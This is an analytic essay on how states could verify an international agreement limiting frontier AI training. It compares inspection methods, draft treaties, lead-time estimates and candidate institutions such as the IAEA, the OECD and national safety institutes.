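The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, makes a more cautious case. In a report for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report describes a low-tech inspection in which international inspectors visit a data center, count the chips, look for signs of tampering, audit the security and install cameras. MIRI thinks governments could do this "almost immediately with current technology".

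This kind of inspection would mainly show where the chips are. One of the report's simpler ideas for checking how they are used is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but chips answering customers' questions need to exchange much less. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could then still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run.

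Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would suit an agreement that banned large training runs altogether. It would be of little use in a data center where some large runs were still legal, and a training method that needed less communication would weaken it.

Scher and Thiergart are much less optimistic about the other methods they reviewed, and think the vast majority need years of research and development. MIRI supports a fast start to verification if a crisis demands one, but it urges governments to begin the research now because verification would then be more secure and require fewer sacrifices.

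### The agency in the draft treaty

MIRI has also outlined a possible new agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Companies would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and smaller runs would face no oversight. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and their numbers are guesses.

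All member states would meet at least once a year to set policy and adopt the budget, with one vote each. A 15-member Executive Council would supervise the work. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten seats would rotate among regions. A Technical Secretariat under a director-general would employ the inspectors, with separate divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and monitoring research. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits for 30 days without waiting for the Executive Council.

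If someone presented credible evidence of a secret project, a simple majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the team.

No country would have a veto on the council, so eight other members could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data center against that government's wishes. It is hard to imagine either country agreeing to this. A later draft for the institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps most of the technical rules but gives the United States and China control.

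| | Tentative draft | Later draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member |
| Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The agency, with silence for 30 days counting as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must both agree |
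| Regular budget | Paid by all member states | Paid by the council's members |

The later version looks more realistic and is also closer to whole-lab inspection. Its inspectors would read the training code and data on site but could not take any data away. The "Coalition Technical Body" that replaces the agency would coordinate the two governments' own checks on each other.

Under both drafts, states would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it to a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations at 40% of full speed, so clusters below the limit pose little risk on their own. But about 240 could do it within the 120 days. At the drafters' figure of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $7.5 million, which a medium-sized company could afford.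 States would therefore still have most of the search to do after a quick count at the biggest data centers.

The new agency would also have to supervise the move while it was still hiring. Governments would need to recruit inspectors after signing the treaty but before it took effect, as the United States did for the 1987 missile treaty.

The drafts deal with the missing hardware by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Inspections could in principle start early, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without seeing any confidential information on it. However, at the price above, a data center with 100,000 chips switched off would have more than $3 billion of idle equipment. Owners would have a strong reason to accept intrusive inspections instead, and an equally strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

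The drafters chose a new agency partly because they saw no alternative. They note that states could give the IAEA work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the agency had existed for more than a decade, and that AI has no such body. By that reasoning, a competent body would be welcome if someone built it beforehand. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path in which the United States and China start researching verification in the first stage, then warn each other of major training runs and test their methods together before the full agreement takes effect. They offer this path as an illustration, not a recommendation, but it involves considerable advance preparation.

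### What past treaties did

To find out who usually carries out inspections, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage inspections of each other, but hundreds of separate arrangements would be very hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat also makes it harder for an accused state to dismiss a finding as political.

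They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs a purpose-built inspectorate. Its institutions would be modeled on those of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), and its technical monitoring would borrow from the nuclear test-ban system. They do not want to put the IAEA on "extra 'AI' duty". They give no separate argument against the agency, but three differences between AI and older arms control may explain why they prefer a new body. Chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors must often judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of detecting a banned substance. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work. AI inspectors could also earn much more in other jobs.

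By the Uppsala group's figures, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or roughly 4 to 37 times as much. A new inspectorate could set its own salaries, whereas an existing agency would find it hard to pay AI specialists that much and still treat its nuclear inspectors fairly. Three hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, close to the estimated cost of the 1988 missile inspectorate in today's money. The new body could also avoid the OPCW's rule that staff leave after seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

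The historical figures support a *new* body less than the conclusion implies. The category of institutional inspectors appears to include both organizations that a treaty created and existing ones that it used. The 47.4% rate therefore shows that large treaties often rely on institutions, but not whether new institutions work better. It also means that more than half of the mechanisms in those treaties did not use institutional inspectors. If the first AI agreement is between the United States and China, the same data support having the two countries inspect each other, as Choussat and Khoja propose.

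The Uppsala design relies first on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This could avoid the political deadlock that often protects a great power's friends, but the triggers would have to be accurate. If the system checked 1,000 compliant data centers every month and wrongly flagged 5% of them, inspectors would make 50 unnecessary visits a month. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when data centers cooperate, but that no systematic tests were found against operators who try to disguise training.

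### What remains to be built, tested and installed

Harack and colleagues classify data-center rules as unverifiable today but expect them to become verifiable within a few years. In their summary chart, they assume five years of serious effort. Work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification.

The time is needed because inspectors would have to confirm that a computation was legal without seeing it. As a data center worked, its equipment would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data, including the training program and the model. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the operator cannot later swap in different data without causing a mismatch. The operator would then send the real data to the neutral data center that both countries trust, where software would check that the data matched the codes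 and test whether the work had followed the rules.

Engineers could produce the codes using security features that some leading chips already have, or using new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think that focused teams might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. The rest of the system would take longer. Governments would need to build the neutral data center, find out whether the security features could withstand a determined state, and work out how to inspect and then continuously monitor all the equipment. Nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install the network devices on a large scale.

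*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation that the others missed. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use.

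Baker and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. How much assurance is unclear, because a violation known only to a few loyal people might never come out. Determined states could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, and Baker and colleagues list what is missing.

Some of the missing items still have to be built, including secure chip designs that outsiders can examine, the recording devices and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Researchers also need software that can check whether the recorded data match the work a company declared. All of this then needs testing in pilot projects and by experts who try to defeat it. Chip companies would then have to adopt the new designs, and data centers would have to install the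 devices or replace chips that were too insecure.

Replacing chips would take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and that those chips would need about four more years to become common enough, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart favor attaching a secure processor to existing chips, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

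| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Almost immediate once inspectors have access | MIRI |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
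| Complete system for data-center rules | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New chips that count their own operations | 5.5 to 8 years, including time to spread | Ansari |

These are expert guesses about equipment that mostly doesn't exist, and some are more than a year old. Engineers have made progress since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster at its link to the outside world. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher measured the electrical current of a working Nvidia chip to check what it was doing. But that test covered one chip in a laboratory, and verification might have to work on 100,000 chips in a data center whose owner may be hostile. The field is also still tiny. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building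 a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

### Whether states would let the inspectors in

The two camps mostly agree about the technology. Choussat and Khoja accept that privacy-preserving tools cannot yet withstand a determined state. Harack and colleagues accept that governments could set up a scheme based on people comparatively quickly, but would not want an agreement to depend on it. Their estimate of a few years rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a treaty might cover military and intelligence uses of AI, so verification would have to protect secrets. If the United States and China were willing to show each other those secrets, much of the work that Harack and colleagues list would be unnecessary.

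The disagreement is therefore about whether governments would accept intrusive inspection as a substitute for tools that protect their secrets. Harack and colleagues accept part of the argument for whole-lab inspection, that it would not harm security if a rival's spies could already see everything an inspector would see. But they do not expect spying to be that reliable, or equally good on both sides, because security practices change and each country's spies have different successes. A stolen file also reveals much less than permanent access to a company's code and messages, so Choussat and Khoja probably understate what the companies would lose.

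If a slowdown barred both countries from using new training methods, neither would gain much by learning the other's secret methods. But the agreement might collapse, and both countries would then resume the race with each other's best ideas. The country that had been ahead would lose more, which gives the United States a particular reason to refuse.

As of late 2026, neither government appears close to accepting this. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a September article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate about a slowdown as trying to contain China. It also cited US House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Some scholars are more open to the idea. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026),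 by a group that includes researchers from both countries, argues that verification could expand what the two governments can agree on.

Choussat and Khoja expect attitudes to change after a severe shock, such as mass unemployment or a military confrontation over AI. They may be right, since governments have accepted intrusive inspections that once seemed impossible. But fear can also make a government more secretive. Harack and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security system protecting his regime.

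Classified projects are the hardest case. A commenter on the copy of the proposal posted to the forum LessWrong objected that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology, and that inspectors would never see a secret site. The reply was that other governments could track the chips, treat a refusal of inspection as evidence of guilt, and respond with pressure or even sabotage, as they have with nuclear enrichment plants. This might work against a weak country, but sabotaging an American or Chinese military data center could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is a poor substitute for access.

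States might accept some kinds of inspection much sooner than others. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data center would learn very little beyond the layout, the equipment and how it is connected, which is mostly what the visit is meant to check. They see the missile-treaty inspections as an encouraging precedent for such visits. Those inspections are a much weaker precedent for inspecting a whole lab, because the inspectors at Votkinsk could not enter the factory, let alone read the engineers' messages.

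Better hardware may not be enough to verify compliance with rules about research. A device can show that a chip ran a certain program, but somebody may still have to decide whether the program was forbidden research or ordinary product development. The kind of human judgment Choussat and Khoja describe could remain necessary even after the privacy-preserving tools are ready.

Governments can test parts of both approaches before they agree on anything. The United States could place its own inspectors inside American AI companies and see whether they find violations that a referee has planted. It could also test methods while enforcing export controls, because it already wants to know where its restricted chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor tells someone inside a foreign data center where to point the camera, and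 suggests that methods proven this way could later help verify an international agreement.

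## What a predecessor would save

How much time an existing organization could save depends on what it already has and on which task takes longest.

### The four candidates compared

| | Safety institutes | IAEA | OECD | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Model testers, little chip expertise | A few hundred inspectors, few AI specialists | Policy analysts, no inspectors | 40 part-time experts and a small secretariat |
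| Access to AI companies and chips | Some models, mostly by permission | None | Written answers from about 25 organizations | Published research and informal advice |
| US and China | US only | Both | US only | Experts from both, but the US voted against their appointment |
| Legal authority | Varies by country, none across borders | Nuclear sites only | None over AI companies | Cannot demand documents |
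| Handling of secrets | Good inside governments, weak across the network | Established rules and a good record | Publishes companies' answers | No system for confidential evidence |
| Speed of a new mandate | Months, if members agree | Years for a new legal role | About a year for voluntary reporting | Weeks for a working group, longer for anything that needs the General Assembly |

None of the four has access to chips, although counting chips would probably be an inspectorate's first task. The candidates with the least power could change direction fastest, because governments can let a network or a panel study verification without obliging anyone to open a data center.

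The IAEA's clearest advantage over the other candidates is its record of keeping secrets. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes a 1998 history in which the agency reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. This is the agency's own account, and a power reactor's plans are worth less to a rival than a frontier model's code. It is still better evidence than any other candidate can offer companies worried about leaks.

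China's absence from the network may be easier to fix than its absence from the OECD. In April 2025, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* reported that China had created an AI safety institute and signaled that it wanted to work with the Western ones. If so, the network has an obvious institution to invite, though its members might still refuse.

### A worked example of lead time

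The numbers in this example are illustrative, not forecasts. They count months from the political decision to verify.

Suppose states want hardware that can check how data centers use their chips. Legal authority takes 6 months, staffing takes 12 and methods take 18. Work on all three goes on in parallel. Installation starts when all three are ready and takes another 9 months. The lead time is therefore:

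lead time = longest of (legal authority, staffing, methods) + installation = 18 + 9 = 27 months

Simple human inspection, in which people count chips and read records, needs much less development. Methods take 2 months and installation takes 1.

| Case | Legal authority | Staffing | Methods | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, no preparation | 6 | 12 | 18 | 9 | **27** |
| Hardware, staff ready | 6 | 0 | 18 | 9 | **27** |
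| Hardware, methods ready | 6 | 12 | 0 | 9 | **21** |
| Hardware, methods and staff ready | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | **15** |
| Human inspection, no preparation | 6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | **13** |
| Human inspection, staff on loan | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **7** |

Even with staff ready, the hardware case takes 27 months. Finishing the methods in advance removes 18 months of work but saves only six months, because the inspectorate then has to wait for staff. A program that shortened the work on methods from 18 months to 12 would save the same six months at lower cost.

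Permanent staff also save no more time than staff on loan if governments can lend people within three months. With either kind of staff, the hardware case with ready methods takes 15 months, and human inspection takes seven. Obtaining legal authority is then the slowest task, and hiring more people will not speed it up. The American missile inspectors needed about seven months in 1988, when the Pentagon could reassign its officers.

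However, there are few specialists for governments to borrow. Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on verification technology. Milton runs Amodo, a company that develops this technology, and so has an interest in making the field look neglected, but even several times that number would not be enough to staff an inspectorate. Paying for research on methods would also help with this shortage, since the people who build the devices could later train the inspectors.

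Installation is different because it comes after everything else, so each month cut from it shortens the total by a month. If building new data centers with space and connections for monitoring devices cut installation from nine months to five, every hardware case in the table would be four months shorter.

The results also depend heavily on allowing six months for legal authority. Suppose the agreement has many members and needs two years to enter into force, which is still less than the chemical weapons ban took. The hardware case would then take 33 months even if methods and staff were completely ready in advance, the same as with no preparation. Advance preparation is therefore worth most if the United States and China quickly reach a bilateral agreement. A large treaty would leave governments more time to prepare after signature, provided that they used it.

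In practice, some tasks would have to wait for others. Inspectors can't finish their training until they have procedures to learn. The work on methods also has to happen in order, because Baker and colleagues want experts to attack the pilot devices before anyone manufactures them. If the attackers broke a device in month 17, its designers might need another year. Finding such a flaw before month 1 could save far more than six months.

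Human inspectors and hardware provide different things, so governments would probably want both, with inspectors arriving in month 7 and hardware following when it was ready. The hardware would arrive 20 months after the inspectors without preparation, or eight months after them if methods and staff were ready. A declared data center with 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples could complete about 21 successive runs of 10^26 operations in 20 months, and about eight in eight months. Until the hardware arrived, other governments would have to rely on inspectors to catch a forbidden run from records and interviews. Shortening this period is a good reason to begin work on the hardware now, even for people who favor a fast start.

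### When preparation is worth its cost

Preparation is worth paying for if:

p × m × v > c + s

Here p is the chance of an agreement that would use the preparation, m is the number of months saved, and v is the value of having verification a month earlier. c is the cost in money, and s is the expected harm from side effects (negative if they do more good than harm).

Suppose research on methods costs $20 million a year for five years, the chance of an agreement is 10%, and the research would save six months if there is one. The expected saving is 0.6 months for $100 million. Ignoring side effects, the research is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $167 million.

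The draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unverified chips switched off, and 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion at the prices used in the drafts. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, leaving them idle wastes about $65 million a month. Only three idle data centers with that many chips would be enough to justify the research. This estimate leaves out any safety benefit of earlier verification, which is the purpose of the agreement but much harder to price.

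Permanent staff are harder to justify. Three hundred specialists at $1 million a year would cost $1.5 billion over five years. Once the methods are ready, employing them would save another six months, or an expected 0.6 months given the 10% chance of an agreement. To justify the cost, each month saved would have to be worth $2.5 billion, the equivalent of about 38 idle data centers. That many might well be idle under a strict agreement, but a list of specialists whom governments could borrow would save the same six months for much less.

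Current spending is far below the level in this example. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one family of secure chip devices. They expected another $2–10 million from a program announced in 2025, though not all of it would go to verification. Milton estimates that total spending so far on technical research into international AI verification is under £15 million, roughly what the hypothetical program would spend in one year.

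The chance of an agreement is the least certain number in the calculation. At 5%, a month would have to be worth $333 million to justify the research, and at 30% only $56 million. Demand for limits on AI has grown. In October, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). But the industry is divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to go ahead at full speed. It also reported that President Trump had brought executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

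The money would not be entirely wasted if no agreement came. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods would help a government enforce its own rules on AI companies. The research would also let a government that was building advanced AI still choose diplomacy if it found that it could not build it safely. For this reason, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that even a US government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task include a team developing verification.

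Some preparation also becomes harder the longer governments wait. Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain among the measures that need an early start. If a chip passes through three resellers and no one records the sales, inspectors can't easily reconstruct its history later, even with ample funding. Keeping good sales records is cheap and doesn't require choosing among the four candidates.

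### Effects on the agreement itself

Preparation may also change the chance of reaching an agreement, which could matter more than the months saved. Suppose an agreement would last five years and each month is equally valuable. Raising the chance of agreement from 10% to 11% would add an expected 0.6 months of verified limits, the same as saving six months in the earlier calculation. Lowering the chance to 9% would cancel that saving.

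Proven verification methods would probably help governments reach an agreement. Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification has helped bring about international agreements before. Shih and colleagues think joint research that both the United States and China trust could contribute to practical arrangements, though they say the methods still need testing. It would be unwise to expect too much from proven methods, however, since governments waited about sixteen years to act on the test-ban seismologists' basic design.

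A weak organization could reduce the chance of agreement by giving governments an excuse to delay. A government that opposed limits could pay for a working group, praise its progress and insist that negotiations wait for its final report. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* criticizes governments and companies for continuing to publish frameworks for AI while neglecting the institutions that would put them into practice, and another committee could easily produce more such frameworks.

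Refusing to prepare also gives governments an excuse, because they can then say that verification is impossible. The best protection against both excuses is probably a program with deadlines and public tests. If a device survives six months of attacks by American and Chinese engineers, neither government can easily dismiss it or ask for more study. If it fails, negotiators know not to depend on it.

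A predecessor could also lock in the wrong design, as happened with nuclear safeguards. Under the standard agreements of the early 1970s, the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared. Baker reports several explanations: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, thought most states would struggle to produce their own nuclear fuel, considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable, and had no good method for finding hidden facilities. Iraq later ran part of its secret weapons program in buildings next to the ones the agency was inspecting.

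AI safety institutes test models that companies choose to show them, and the OECD collects answers from organizations that choose to respond. An inspectorate that grew out of either might become very good at checking cooperative companies but never learn to look for hidden computing clusters. Its founders might also assume that a large training run needs a single large site. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let many smaller data centers share the work, so a rule that exempted small sites could soon be out of date.

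### Baker's incomplete system

Baker recommends developing affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Baker also recommends building an "initial, incomplete verification system" with enough authority and precedent that states can close its gaps quickly once they want to.

The argument is based on how nuclear verification developed. Safeguards at first covered only research reactors. They expanded during the 1960s to all declared nuclear facilities and, after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was discovered in the 1990s, to undeclared ones in many countries. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify their first arms treaties. They later inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles, and then the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker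 ones, and that the strongest widely used systems have had no known major failures.

Some gaps closed much faster than others. The IAEA's members could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, but broader inspection rights needed ratification country by country, so they took years longer and still apply in fewer places. After 1991 the agency also found that it already had useful powers it had not been using, including environmental sampling.

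For AI, an incomplete system might begin with inspectors counting chips at five large data centers in each country. The agreement would list the kinds of sites that governments could add later and let a technical committee approve new instruments without another ratification. When the hardware was ready, inspectors could install it under their existing authority. In the lead-time example, if methods and staff were also ready, this would remove the six months for legal authority from the hardware case and leave only the nine months of installation.

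Baker acknowledges that negotiators of the nuclear safeguards worried that states could use flexibility to weaken the system. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over changes, which would prevent either from weakening the rules alone but would also slow improvements. They could reduce this delay by agreeing in advance on a test that would automatically qualify new devices for use.

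More fundamentally, this advice gives only limited support to a standing predecessor because none of the four candidates could build such a system by itself. Counting chips at foreign data centers requires the host countries' permission, so Baker's system is closer to a small first agreement than to research before one. Before such an agreement, the nearest substitute would be for countries to volunteer a few sites. The nuclear powers did this when they accepted safeguards at civilian plants to reassure other states that inspections would not put those states at a commercial disadvantage.

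Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a slower route, in which the network of institutes and the series of AI summits could eventually produce an International AI Agency. Trial inspections of data centers would be a fifth phase, and full inspections a long-term goal. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made that agreement necessary, opened for signature only in 1968, so most of those thirteen years are weak evidence of how long inspectors need to prepare.

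The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, also favor gradual growth. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes a coordinating body that could later set standards for verification. States could limit market access for those that did not comply. That would give countries a reason to join, which a purely technical body can't offer, but it would also make the body look more threatening to governments that dislike global rules.

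### An Australian program

A single country could start work without waiting for any of the four organizations. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, on 28 September 2026, proposes that Australia pay for a research program on AI verification. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which has experience checking nuclear and chemical commitments, would define the program's scope with the government's new AI Safety Institute, which has expertise in AI models. Universities, start-ups and data center operators could take part.

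Neither office has the job today. The safeguards office deals only with nuclear and chemical matters, and the institute has no explicit mandate for verification. The institute is also small, with funding of 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, or about 7.5 million a year. It opened on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. That was about six months after the government announced it, which suggests that a willing government can set up an office fairly quickly, although an advisory body needs far fewer powers than an inspectorate.

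The Lowy article favors Australia mainly because the country has no frontier AI company to protect and no frontier program that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing would not see a US ally as neutral. This matters less for research than for inspections, because Australia could publish its designs and let Chinese engineers try to break them, rather than ask China to trust its findings.

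In the lead-time example, the program would mainly shorten the time needed to develop methods and install equipment. Australia has 160 data centers and another 90 in development. The article suggests that the government support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and let researchers in. New data centers could include the equipment from the start, which would show how much installation time this saves.

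One suggested project is to distinguish AI training from other work by its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart explain why this may be hard if a state cheats. If training typically uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering customers uses 20%, the state could slow training to 20% so that it looked like customer traffic. A run that would have taken 29 days on 100,000 chips would then take 58, which a determined government might accept. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors see the code briefly while they record the electrical pattern of each permitted job. Inspectors would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. Pilot projects in Australia could test this with operators' consent, as long as some operators were told to cheat.

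Britain could run a similar program with better access to models. Milton wants the British AI Security Institute to set up a verification team, and notes that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Britain's cybersecurity agency could help test the devices by attacking them. The country also has a useful precedent from around 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton estimates that £10 million would put Britain at the front of the field, which is plausible given how little anyone has spent so far.

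Either program would avoid several of the problems listed in the table. It would not need a vote in Vienna or New York, and it could hire chip engineers without changing an international organization's salary scale.

### Dividing the work

Governments could also divide the work according to what each organization does best. The safety institutes would develop tests that give the same result in different countries. National programs in Australia, Britain and elsewhere would build the hardware and try to break it. The IAEA could share its inspection manuals and help train people to work under escort. The OECD could draft a common format for chip records, and the UN panel could recommend rules for counting operations.

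The panel could build on existing work. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the panel, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to verify because nobody can yet reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings to an outside party.

This arrangement resembles the "federated network" that the Atlantic Council article recommends. Existing institutions would share methods and reporting standards instead of answering to a central authority, and technical cooperation would begin without waiting for a political agreement. The article covers trust in AI generally, including privacy and data quality, so its model needs some adjustment for arms control. Institutions that exchange lessons can tolerate a slow member, but an inspectorate can't start until its slowest essential part is ready. If four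 organizations finished their work and nobody built the hardware, the lead time in the example would still be 27 months.

National intelligence agencies would probably remain responsible for finding hidden sites, as in the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Relying on intelligence tips failed in Iraq, but the United States and China both have large intelligence agencies and strong reasons to watch each other well, since each is the other's main rival.

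According to the Lowy article, nothing joins the two relevant offices in Canberra. This division of labor would have the same problem on a larger scale. Someone would have to keep a single list of unfinished tasks, find out which one was holding up the rest and move money to it. A joint US-Chinese office would be the natural choice, since those two governments would have to accept the results. If they won't create one, Australia or Britain could do the job with a small staff and invite both governments to send engineers.
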